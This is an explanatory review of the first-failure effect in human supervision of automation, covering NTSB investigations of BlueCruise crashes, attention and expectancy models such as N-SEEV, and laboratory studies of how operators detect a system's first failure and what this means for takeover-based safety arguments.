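# The first-failure effect and the validity of takeover experiments used in safety arguments

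## What the first-failure effect is and why safety arguments depend on takeover figures

The first-failure effect is the tendency of people supervising an automated system to miss its first failure more often than later ones, or to respond to it more slowly. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have looked for the effect among pilots, drivers and laboratory volunteers, and their results do not all agree. The effect matters because engineers design many cars and aircraft on the assumption that a person will take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. Much of the evidence that people do so in time comes from short simulator sessions, where participants often expect a failure or go through several.

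### A crash in San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in a Ford Mustang Mach-E that he had bought new and driven for nearly 12,000 miles. He was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways while the driver watches the road. A Honda was stopped ahead of him in the center lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

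The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered before impact. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver, controlling her speed herself, had come up behind the Honda a few seconds earlier and changed lanes in time.

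The Ford driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The car alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but only because he had looked away for too long, not because of the Honda. NTSB attributed his failure to respond to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It also judged that he knew the system well, based on the car's mileage, his having bought it new, and what he had told Ford's staff (he declined to speak to the investigators). This doesn't establish whether BlueCruise had missed a stopped car with him at the wheel before, so the crash doesn't prove a first-failure effect. It does illustrate how a first failure in service could happen to a practised driver on a quiet road, with no sign from the car that it has missed something.

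### Failures, takeovers and time

Whether BlueCruise failed that night depends on what counts as the system. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped vehicles, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. So it is possible that no part broke. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a reply to a paper by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that the concept of automation failure runs into limits as the boundaries of "the system" expand, and favors keeping several definitions in use. In the Ford's case, the cruise control on its own may have done what its designers intended, but the car and driver together plainly failed.

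For studying takeovers, it is useful to define automation failure from the operator's point of view. An automation failure occurs whenever the automation does not do a job the operator is relying on it to do, whether because of a fault or because the situation is outside its design. A takeover occurs when a person resumes control from automation, and a takeover request is a signal from the automation telling the person to do so.

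A silent failure comes with no alert or takeover request. Design guidance discourages such failures. For example, *Automation*, a chapter of human factors requirements from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes the rule that an automated system should inform the user when it fails or degrades. But a system can only report problems it detects. The Ford's emergency braking was switched on but never activated, because the car had not detected a hazard.

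The research often uses two measures of time. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first control action. The time budget runs from the same starting point to when the automation reaches its limit. To avoid a crash, the driver has to take over with enough of the time budget left for braking or steering to work.

The time budget depends on the road and the speed as much as on the automation. In a second BlueCruise crash that NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia, the sight line to a stopped car was at least 524 feet. The driver, who was impaired by alcohol, had about 5 seconds at 71 mph and would have had 7.9 at the posted limit of 45 mph. Traffic can shorten the time budget further. Fortune (2019) reported that a Tesla sped up after a vehicle ahead of it changed lanes, then hit a fire truck at 31 mph. The driver had bought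 the car about six months earlier, partly for its Autopilot driver assistance system. He said he had been looking forward but could not see the truck in time; a witness said he had been looking down at what appeared to be a mobile device.

The San Antonio driver has no takeover time because he never took over. Events like his count toward the miss rate, the share of events that operators fail to notice or respond to. Readers need both measures, because an average takeover time that includes only the people who responded can look acceptable even when many others did nothing.

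What the driver is supposed to be doing when the failure comes depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard classification, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Most takeover research on cars concerns Levels 2 and 3:

- At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system.
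- At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request.

A Level 2 driver is meant to catch a silent failure, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to be reading email when it happens and has no reason to look up.

### Two meanings of the phrase

A first failure is the first automation failure that a given operator encounters with a given system. A driver can therefore still have a first failure even if the fleet has already logged thousands. The first-failure effect is the tendency of operators to detect or respond to that failure less well than later ones. In an experiment, it would appear as a higher miss rate, a longer takeover time, or both, compared with later failures of similar difficulty.

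In *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, a review of experiments for the US Army, Wickens and Xu (2002) made the same distinction between what is lost at the first failure and what is lost at later ones. They also found only a weak link between how reliable an automated system is and how much is lost when it fails. If that is right, researchers have to measure how well people handle a failure, because they can't work it out from the system's reliability figures.

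Other authors use the phrase for an effect on trust. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of brain responses to errors by automated agents, describes it as a strong anchoring effect of the first failure on a person's later interactions with the system. A related claim is that trust drops more after a first failure than after later ones. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose over the first interactions, fell after a takeover or a malfunction, and then recovered as the drive went on.

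The performance effect is on how the driver responds during the failure, and the trust effect is on how much the driver trusts the car afterwards. The two could well be connected, since a driver who trusts the car less after one failure may watch it more closely and catch the next. But either can occur alone. A driver might brake in time and still trust the car less, or miss a harmless failure and trust the car as much as before. The performance effect is the relevant one for a safety argument that rests on takeovers.

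Several other phenomena are easy to confuse with the first-failure effect. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over a period of monitoring, and it can affect later failures as well as the first. Automation complacency means monitoring automation less often than its real failure risk warrants. It is a possible cause of the first-failure effect, and the NTSB saw complacency in the San Antonio driver, but a person can be complacent for years without encountering a failure. Startle is a brief involuntary reaction to something sudden, which may disrupt an operator's response even after the operator has noticed the failure. Cognitive lock-up is fixation on one fault while another develops. Unlike the first-failure effect, it makes the response to the second failure worse than the response to the first.

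### Three conditions of expectation

Studies of takeover compare events under three conditions that are often run together:

1. An unannounced first event. Nobody has told the operator that a failure is coming, and the operator has not yet met one with this system.
2. A later event. Nobody need have announced this one either, but the operator has already seen the system fail, perhaps ten minutes ago.
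3. An announced event. The experimenter has told the operator that a failure will come, and sometimes what kind or roughly when.

They differ in expectancy, which is how likely the operator thinks an event is at that moment. Forewarning is anything that alerts participants to a possible failure, including instructions, practice trials and the experimental setting.

A participant's first failure is not always unexpected, because the briefing may have fully announced it. The response to an announced failure is weak evidence of how people respond to an unannounced one. Comparing a first failure with a later one does not isolate the effect of expectancy, because by the later one the participant has both learned to expect failures and practised handling one. Comparing announced with unannounced first failures comes closer to doing so.

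Some evidence suggests that expectancy matters a great deal. The NTSB cited two laboratory studies in which people looked for hazards in very brief views of driving scenes. In a 2019 study by Wolfe and others, half of the scenes contained a hazard, and participants needed views of only a quarter of a second (for younger people) to just under half a second (for older ones) to reach 80% accuracy. In a 2022 study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The comparison between the studies is rough, and participants watched footage without supervising any automation, but a hazard rate of 1% is probably closer than 50% to the rate on a quiet highway.

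Real drivers also get a weak form of forewarning. The Ford's manual includes a warning that the driver is responsible for watching the road at all times, but it does not specifically mention that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles. By NTSB's account, the San Antonio driver understood the system's limitations. A driver can know that a system can fail and still think it very unlikely to fail in the next minute. On an almost empty highway at 9:48 p.m., the San Antonio driver had little reason to think otherwise. Of the three conditions, the unannounced first event most resembles his situation.

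### The safety argument

A safety argument is a reasoned case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the system relies on a person as its backup, the argument has roughly this form:

1. The automation fails at some rate, *r*.
2. When it fails, the operator takes over in time with probability *p*.
3. Researchers measured *p* in an experiment.
4. The measured value of *p* holds in service.
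5. Therefore failures that nobody handles occur at a rate of *r* × (1 − *p*), which is low enough for the risk to be acceptable.

Developers do not always write down a value for *p*, but a company that relies on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph is still assuming one.

The question is whether premise 4 is true. It is a claim of external validity, which is how far a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Even if an experiment measures *p* accurately, so that premise 3 is true, premise 4 can be false because the participants were more prepared for a failure than drivers on the road are.

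Some invented numbers show how much could hang on this. Suppose that each participant in a simulator meets ten failures, and that people take over in time at 70% of first failures and 98% of later ones. Pooling all the events gives a *p* of about 95%. Now suppose that the real system fails once in 10,000 hours of use, and that each driver uses it for 300 hours a year over ten years. The average driver then meets *N* = 0.3 failures in all that time. If failures strike at random at a constant rate, the share of them that are somebody's first is

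(1 − e^(−*N*)) / *N*

which comes to 86% for *N* = 0.3. In the simulator the share was 10%. Weighting the two success rates by the road's proportions gives a *p* of about 74%, so drivers would fail to take over in time at 26% of failures, where the safety argument allowed for 5%. Unhandled failures would be more than five times as common as claimed.

Even that is generous to the drivers, because it assumes they respond to a second failure years after the first as well as they would to one a few minutes later. In the formula, better automation also means a smaller *N*, and as *N* shrinks, the share of first failures approaches 100%. The total number of unhandled failures still falls, because there are fewer failures to handle, but a *p* pooled from many failures per participant predicts drivers' responses less well. If people handled first failures as well as later ones, the mix would make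 no difference and this particular objection to premise 4 would disappear.

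## Theories of why the first failure is handled worse

Someone who has already seen a system fail has more reason to expect another failure, probably watches the system more closely, and has had some practice at taking over. Any of these could explain why later failures go better, and each makes its own prediction:

- If the cause is low expectancy, people should respond worse to any failure they think unlikely, even one they know perfectly well how to handle.
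- If attention has moved to other tasks, people should miss failures mainly when they have something else to look at and the failure is inconspicuous.
- If people lack practice with the takeover itself, they should notice a first failure as readily as a later one and then fumble it, by hesitating or steering too hard.

The cause matters for a safety argument. If drivers handle the first failure worse because they lack practice, one good training session might be enough, and success rates for later failures would then be a fair guide to how trained drivers perform. If they handle it worse because they don't expect a failure, it is harder to keep them expecting one, because every uneventful trip gives them a reason to expect another.

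### Rare events and slow responses

In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that people respond more slowly when they are less certain which signal is coming. For a single event of probability *p*, the Hick-Hyman relation is

response time = *a* + *b* × log₂(1/*p*)

Here *a* is the response time for an event that is certain to come, and *b* is the extra time for each halving of the probability. If *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds, the response takes 0.35 seconds for an event with even odds, 1.7 seconds for a one-in-a-thousand event, and 3.2 seconds for a one-in-a-million event.

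The relation predicts slower responses but not misses, because the formula gives a finite and usually short time for any probability above zero. The Honda in San Antonio was in view for about 12 seconds, so even a three-second delay would have left the Ford driver time to brake or change lanes. The one-in-a-million figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used much likelier signals. The participants were also waiting for a signal and could hardly have missed it.

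Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, divide the handling of an unexpected event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. Low expectancy may delay all three, but they think it matters more that people can fail to notice the event altogether. People often respond slowly to somewhat surprising events, which they call gray swans, and may never notice truly surprising ones, which they call black swans.

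Surprise may not fully explain even the slowing. In Hick's and Hyman's tasks, a rare signal also called for a rare response. *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) makes this criticism of the original experiments and many follow-ups. Part of the delay could come from making an unusual movement, which is closer to lack of practice than to low expectancy.

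### Why operators look elsewhere

One explanation for misses is that the operator is not looking. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation complacency arises mostly when people have several tasks at once and monitoring the automation competes with manual tasks for their attention. Shifting attention to the manual tasks helps as long as the automation works, and each stretch without a failure encourages people to shift more of it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

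The SEEV model, which Wickens and others developed to predict where pilots look, turns an account like this into numbers. It divides the scene into areas, such as the view out of the window and each instrument, and scores how strongly each area attracts the eyes:

attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term has its own weight.

- **Salience** is how much something stands out from its background. A flashing red warning is highly salient, and a gray car on a gray road is not.
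- **Effort** is the cost of moving attention to the area. It grows with distance, which is why the model subtracts it.
- **Expectancy** is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there. Modelers usually base it on bandwidth, the rate at which the area changes.
- **Value** is the priority of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the relevance of events there to that task.

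For a driver using reliable automation, the road has high value but low expectancy, because the car nearly always deals with whatever is on it. A phone has less value but offers something new every few seconds, so the driver's eyes can drift to it even if the driver believes the road matters more. The low-expectancy and misplaced-attention explanations therefore overlap, because expectancy is one of the things that direct attention. But attention can also move for other reasons, such as when another task becomes urgent.

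SEEV covers routine scanning. Its extension N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing, adds an event that the operator needs to notice, and produces a miss rate as follows:

1. A simulated eye scans the cockpit as SEEV predicts, at two fixations per second.
2. An event appears somewhere, with its own salience, expectancy and value.
3. The program records how long the eye takes to reach the event, which depends partly on where the eye was when the event began.
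4. A thousand runs give a distribution of noticing times.
5. The miss rate is the share of runs in which the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds.

A simplified calculation shows how a modest shift of attention can produce many more misses. The eye makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. If each has an independent chance *q* of landing on the event, the miss rate is (1 − *q*)¹⁵, which is 21% when *q* is 10%, 46% when *q* is 5%, and 86% when *q* is 1%.

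Wickens and colleagues tested N-SEEV against pilot miss rates they pooled from 25 flight-simulator studies. They compared six conditions in three pairs: events outside the window and in the cockpit, first and later events, and flights with and without a "highway-in-the-sky" display, which shows the pilot a path to follow. They set expectancy to 0 for first events and 0.2 for later ones. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at *r* = .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

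This is a respectable result for a model developed on routine scanning and expected events, and it compares well with the rest of the field. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, examined 17 efforts to model pilot error and found that only nine had data for even a partial validation.

Still, the correlation of .73 is based on only six points, and its 95% confidence interval, by the standard formula, runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues deliberately picked contrasts with large, reliable effects. They also chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these same miss rates, so the test was not fully independent of the data.

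The model did worst at predicting the gap between first and later events, which was 2.7 times the predicted size. Wickens and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that more of the first-event studies used the highway display, which draws pilots' eyes down to the instruments and raises the miss rate by itself. The other is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones. If so, the step from thinking a failure unlikely to not having thought of it at all raises the miss rate more than the model's linear scale allows.

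Even a perfect fit would not prove that attention is the whole cause. N-SEEV covers only noticing, so a pilot who sees the problem at once and then mishandles it counts as a success. The model also assumes that people notice any event their eyes reach. That is doubtful for very rare events, since volunteers in the study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe often missed hazards in the brief road scenes they were shown.

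### How one failure changes expectations

If expectancy matters, a first failure should improve the response to the next one by changing what the operator believes. Suppose that a driver thinks the automation fails on one trip in 1,000, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 100 trips. In effect the driver starts out with 0.1 failures in 100 trips. After *n* more trips with *k* failures, the estimated failure rate is

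(0.1 + *k*) / (100 + *n*)

Statisticians call this beta-binomial updating. After 200 trips without a failure, the estimate has fallen to 0.1/300, or 1 in 3,000. If the automation fails on the next trip, the estimate jumps to 1.1/301, or about 1 in 274. It then falls again with each reliable trip, but takes almost 3,000 of them to return to 1 in 3,000.

This calculation gives old and new experience equal weight, and people don't seem to do that. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed experiments by Hutchinson and others in which students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each classification, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The most recent outcome had a large effect on their estimates, which equal weighting cannot explain.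 One alternative that Strickland and colleagues considered is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *λ* × (outcome − old estimate)

For a failure rate, the outcome is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the weight of the latest trip. If *λ* is 0.05, the same driver's estimates look very different:

| Point in time | Equal weighting | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the failure | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
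| Just after the failure | 1 in 274 | 1 in 20 |
| 20 reliable trips later | 1 in 292 | 1 in 55 |
| 100 reliable trips later | 1 in 365 | 1 in 3,400 |

Under the delta rule, the driver is much more alarmed by the failure and has forgotten it after 100 trips. It is uncertain how well either column describes real drivers. The students' adviser was wrong on between 5% and 70% of decisions across experiments and phases, and the students always found out when it was wrong. A driver who doesn't notice a harmless failure learns nothing from it, so in terms of expectancy they have not yet had a first failure.

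Kraus and colleagues found in simulator drives that trust follows a similar course. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also describes a bias in which failures change trust more than successes do. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) includes this bias in a model that, like the first calculation above, uses a beta distribution. But trust is an attitude, and Wickens warns in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* against using it as a stand-in for how much people depend on automation, because the two are often only weakly correlated.

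Measuring monitoring as well as trust helps. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured both in 40 people using a simulator with Level 3 automation. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the neighboring lane for about 20 seconds, either near the start or near the end. Trust fell at once and recovered gradually. Monitoring rose when the failure began but dropped back just as quickly, and by the end of the drive it did not differ significantly from its level at the start.

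The quick return fits the delta rule better than equal weighting. Under equal weighting, one failure in so little time with the car should have kept people watching for the rest of the drive. But the quick return may be only weak evidence about expectancy, because a swerving car gives people a good reason to look up whether or not they expect it to swerve again.

Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. The delta rule would predict roughly this too, because under that rule the size of the change after a failure hardly depends on how long the automation has been reliable. But with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

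An earlier drive in the same study showed that people can become more watchful before any serious failure. Ebinger and colleagues added heavy rain, slight swerves within the lane and a threat to half of the participants' pay. The share of time participants spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%, and the average number of manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3. In SEEV terms, the swerves probably raised expectancy and the threat to pay probably raised value, but the three changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated. That drive also gave participants some warning before the larger swerves, even though the experimenters told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

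If extra monitoring fades within minutes, the second failure in a simulator session may come when people are most watchful. Drivers on the road would rarely have that advantage. Wickens illustrates this with an automation failure rate of 0.1% in the population, which for the typical individual user amounts to "never".

### Separating expectancy from missing practice

Participants are more likely to expect a second failure in the same session and have also had more practice by then, so researchers need other ways to separate the effects of expectancy and practice. One way is to split the takeover time in two, using an eye tracker to record when the driver first looks at the hazard and the car to record when the driver first acts. If first failures mainly delay the look, low expectancy or misplaced attention is the more likely cause. If drivers look just as promptly but then act late or steer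 badly, lack of practice becomes more plausible. This method can't fully separate the two effects, because surprise can also slow diagnosis.

A takeover request also helps tell these explanations apart. A loud alarm makes a failure much easier to notice, so if first takeovers are still slower than later ones, something after noticing must be responsible. For the same reason, silent failures should produce more outright misses, while failures with a takeover request should mostly produce delays.

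An experiment could also vary expectancy and practice independently. Researchers would warn half of the drivers that a failure was likely, then let half of the warned drivers and half of the unwarned drivers practise taking over at times they knew in advance. That practice would build skill without suggesting that the automation was unreliable. All the drivers would then face the same silent failure. The warning should help even drivers who have never practised if expectancy is the main cause, whereas practised drivers should do well without a warning if practice is. In a related 2017 study, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems examined how prior familiarization with takeover requests affects drivers.

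The two causes may also interact. Dolan (2018), in *Study of airline pilots highlights the danger of relying on predictable scenarios*, reported on research suggesting that people who can perform a task in a predictable situation may not be able to perform it when surprised. If the same is true of drivers, practicing takeovers at known times would help warned drivers much more than unwarned ones, and the two causes couldn't be assessed separately.

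Changing the type of failure would also help separate expectancy from practice. An operator who has seen one instrument fail may be alert to faults in general, but has not practiced handling a fault that needs a different response. If the operator handles the new fault well, that is mostly due to expectancy. Wickens and colleagues included some failures of a different system among the later events they pooled, but did not report them separately from repeats of the same failure.

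The most useful experiment for safety arguments would leave months between the first failure and the second. By then expectancy should have faded, while a skill such as braking during a takeover probably lasts longer. Wickens recommends letting trainees experience a failure before they encounter one in service. He calls this inoculation, and argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from description. One session might protect a driver for years if it works through practice, but if it works mainly through expectancy, the effect could wear off long before the car next fails.

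## Laboratory experiments with a single automation failure

Much of the laboratory research on missed failures grew out of an experiment in which failures were common. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

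The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the routine's failures, while those with variable reliability detected 82%. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

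This fits the idea that people miss failures when other tasks draw their attention away. It also suggests that frequent failures alone do not keep people watching, because the constant-reliability group included people whose automation was poor throughout.

But even the more reliable version of the routine missed about 12% of malfunctions, and real cockpit automation fails far less often. Each participant encountered repeated failures over two hours, so the 33% figure mostly reflects how people handle later failures of a system they already know to be faulty. To find out what happens when automation that has always worked fails, researchers needed to let it fail only once.

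### One failure per session

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a similar flight simulation. One group did all three tasks (tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring), a second only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The automation failed once in a 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or the last ten.

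About half of the people with three tasks missed the failure. They also did worse than participants did when monitoring for engine malfunctions under manual control, so the difficulty of spotting a malfunction while busy can't fully explain the misses. More of them detected the failure when it came early than when it came late. The simple vigilance group showed the same decline, so some of it was probably the ordinary vigilance decrement. People who only monitored the engine did equally well early and late.

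Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the finding in two studies. Participants flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays, and the researchers tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was worse when the system was more reliable and when the monitoring task was more demanding, and it declined as people gained experience with the system. Drivers and pilots have typically had far more than three sessions of trouble-free use, so a one-session experiment may overestimate how well they would detect even a first failure.

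None of this establishes a first-failure effect, because there was no later failure to compare with the first. If half of the participants miss the only failure, they could have missed it because it was the first, because it was hard to see, or because they were tired or overloaded. De Waard's driving study also used one failure and has the same limitation.

Single-failure experiments also need many participants to estimate the miss rate precisely, because each participant provides only one observation. If 10 out of 20 people miss the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Giving each of the 20 people ten failures would produce 200 observations, but only 20 of them would be of first failures.

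An experiment with one failure may be more useful for a safety argument than one that proves the first-failure effect, because most failures in service could be the operator's first. However, participants in these experiments knew that monitoring for failures was part of their task, so they had some forewarning.

### Comparing the first failure with a later one

Thackray and Touchstone, two researchers at the FAA, ran an experiment with only two failures seven years before Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students monitored a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with its altitude printed beside it, moved along two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and each such pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

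Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. It missed two potential collisions, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and the other near the end. The other half had no aid and looked for every pair themselves. The results for the two events that the aid missed were as follows:

| | Early event | Late event |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds; all 20 detected it | 26.0 seconds; 15 of 20 detected it |
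| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds; all 20 detected it | 23.9 seconds; 16 of 20 detected it |

Taken alone, the results for the students with the aid show no first-failure effect. These students took about as long to detect the second failure as the first, and they missed the second more often. But students without the aid also got much slower over the two hours and began to miss events, so tiredness probably hid some of whatever the students with the aid had learned from the first failure. Students with the aid took 14.1 seconds longer than those without it to detect the first failure, but only 2.1 seconds longer to detect the second.

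The first of these delays was statistically significant and the second was not, but that does not establish that the two delays differ from each other. A rough calculation from the published variances, treating the events as independent, gives a difference of 12 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 27. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large first-failure effect on detection time or none.

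Thackray and Touchstone told the students with the aid that it would miss a few conflicts and that catching them was an important part of the job. These students still took twice as long on average to detect the first miss as students without an aid. Some took far longer than that average, so the general warning evidently did not put everyone on guard.

A later experiment was much better designed to isolate the effect of having seen a failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and could carry out the repair. The students could accept the diagnosis at once or first check it by opening the readings for tanks, flow meters and other parts. They also had to log carbon dioxide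 levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. For half of the students this was its first error, while the other half had seen one at the start. Both groups had worked for the same amount of time before the final error, so tiredness could not give either group an advantage.

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20%) followed the wrong advice, compared with 2 (5%) of the 44 who had. This is a large first-failure effect in the strict sense, but it is based on only 11 errors. An exact test on these counts gives *p* = 0.049, and one more error among the students who had seen the aid fail would have raised *p* above 0.1.

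Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a shorter account of the experiment, describes about four hours of training in diagnosing faults by hand. A test on the second day excluded anyone who had not learned to do it. The students who saw an early error had one extra chance to practice overruling the aid, but every participant could work out the right answer, and all had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The 20% is an error rate for trained and forewarned people. In two earlier studies with a similar aid, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so the figure evidently varies widely with the details of the task.

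The students' checking behavior is harder to reconcile with the idea that a failure is soon forgotten. Those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, against 92% for the others, and in the longer version of the session this difference lasted the full two hours. Their trust, however, largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. It also fell less after the second failure than after the first, which is the first-failure effect as it applies to trust. In the driving simulator of Ebinger and colleagues, extra monitoring disappeared within minutes. One possible reason for the difference is that the engineering students had instructions to check every diagnosis, while the drivers were free to watch videos.

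A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the first failure worse either. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, compared with 3 of 22 after twenty. The difference is not significant, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a steadily falling expectancy of failure explained the effect.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, 6 had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 5 had opened all of them, but 4 could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In N-SEEV, an event counts as noticed once the eyes reach it, so those four would count as successes. A researcher who used eye tracking alone to show that drivers were monitoring the road would also count them as successes.

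The effect of the type of automation is less clear. According to Manzey and colleagues, a 2007 study of simulated command and control by Rovira and others found that wrong advice made decisions less accurate, especially when the aid recommended one specific option. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it shows how much harm a failure can do, but not whether the first failure does more harm than later ones. In a separate experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that took over progressively more of the work. Up to half of the students who had an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, regardless of which aid they had.

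### Changing only what people expect

Bowden and colleagues separated expectancy from practice by using only instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, and the automation missed one conflict. They were better at detecting this failure when the instructions had led them to expect low rather than high reliability. Nobody in either condition had seen the automation fail before, so practice cannot account for the difference.

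The experiment also shows that forewarning can change the result at a first failure. Two laboratories could use the same simulator and the same single failure but measure different success rates because one briefing made the automation sound less dependable. The general warning in the experiment by Thackray and Touchstone did not prevent slow detection, but telling people that a failure is more likely now is closer to telling them when to look.

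### Evidence against a robust effect

Sanchez's 2006 doctoral dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, described the evidence for a first-failure effect as limited. It cited Molloy and Parasuraman in favor of the effect and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu against it. Part of the disagreement is over what the term means. Sanchez was discussing the claim that people's trust in automation, and their reliance on it, drop more after the first failure than after later ones. An experiment with only one failure can't establish either that effect or a first-failure effect on performance.

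In the experiment for Sanchez's dissertation, participants drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour, steering by hand while an automated system warned them of deer. They could see outside only while holding down the space bar, so each press showed that they were checking the automation. The system made ten errors, all false alarms for some participants and all missed deer for others. Sanchez either spread the errors throughout the hour or confined them to the first or second half.

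For each error, Sanchez compared how many people checked the view in the 15 seconds before and the 15 seconds after. Each group had ten people. Among younger adults whose automation had been perfect for half an hour, three more people in the false-alarm group and five more in the missed-deer group checked during alarms after the first error. When errors began early, the change was inconsistent, ranging from three more people checking to four fewer.

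Sanchez took this as partial evidence for the effect and suggested that people who encountered errors early had expected little of the automation from the start. Many of them were checking the view from the first minute, so this explanation is plausible. But the groups were small, and the results concern what people did after a failure, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone handled the failure itself.

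Another result from the same experiments is more relevant to performance. After ten errors of one kind, either false alarms or missed deer, the system made a final error of the other kind. Only 12% of the 140 participants caught it, whereas participants caught 54% of the other errors. Each kind was the final error for half of the participants, so the difference is unlikely to come from one kind being harder to catch.

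By that point, these people had seen the automation fail ten times. They had learned when to check it, and had stopped checking at the times when it had always been right. If drivers learn the same way, "first failure" should perhaps mean the first failure of a given kind. A driver who knows that the car sometimes brakes for no reason may be no better prepared, or even worse prepared, for it to miss a stopped vehicle. A larger share of failures in service would then effectively be first failures than a count of all failures suggests.

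*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016) reports the result most directly opposed to the first-failure effect. In this experiment, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions, and some of them faced a second failure soon after the first. They responded more slowly to the second failure than to the first, a pattern known as cognitive lock-up. Earlier research had linked cognitive lock-up to time pressure and to the information that the automation gives about failures, and had found that it varied greatly between people.

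Jipp tested whether working memory and sustained attention explain that variation. People who scored higher on standard tests of these abilities responded faster to both failures, but the advantage was small at the first and larger at the second. This pattern is easier to explain if the second failure is hard because people are still holding the first in mind than if they became careless after the first.

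### Spacing and workload

The time between failures could explain why the results conflict. If the second failure comes while the operator is still dealing with the first, the operator has less attention to spare for it and may handle it worse, even if the first failure made them warier. Half an hour later, the operator has finished with the first failure but still remembers it, and so may handle the second better. Months later, the wariness could have faded, leaving the operator about as good at handling a failure as they were at the start.

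The gap between failures in Jipp's experiment falls within the short period when people do worse. Students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues had between half an hour and two hours between failures, and they did better. The gap of about an hour and a half in the radar experiment should also have helped, but by then the students had been watching a screen for nearly two hours.

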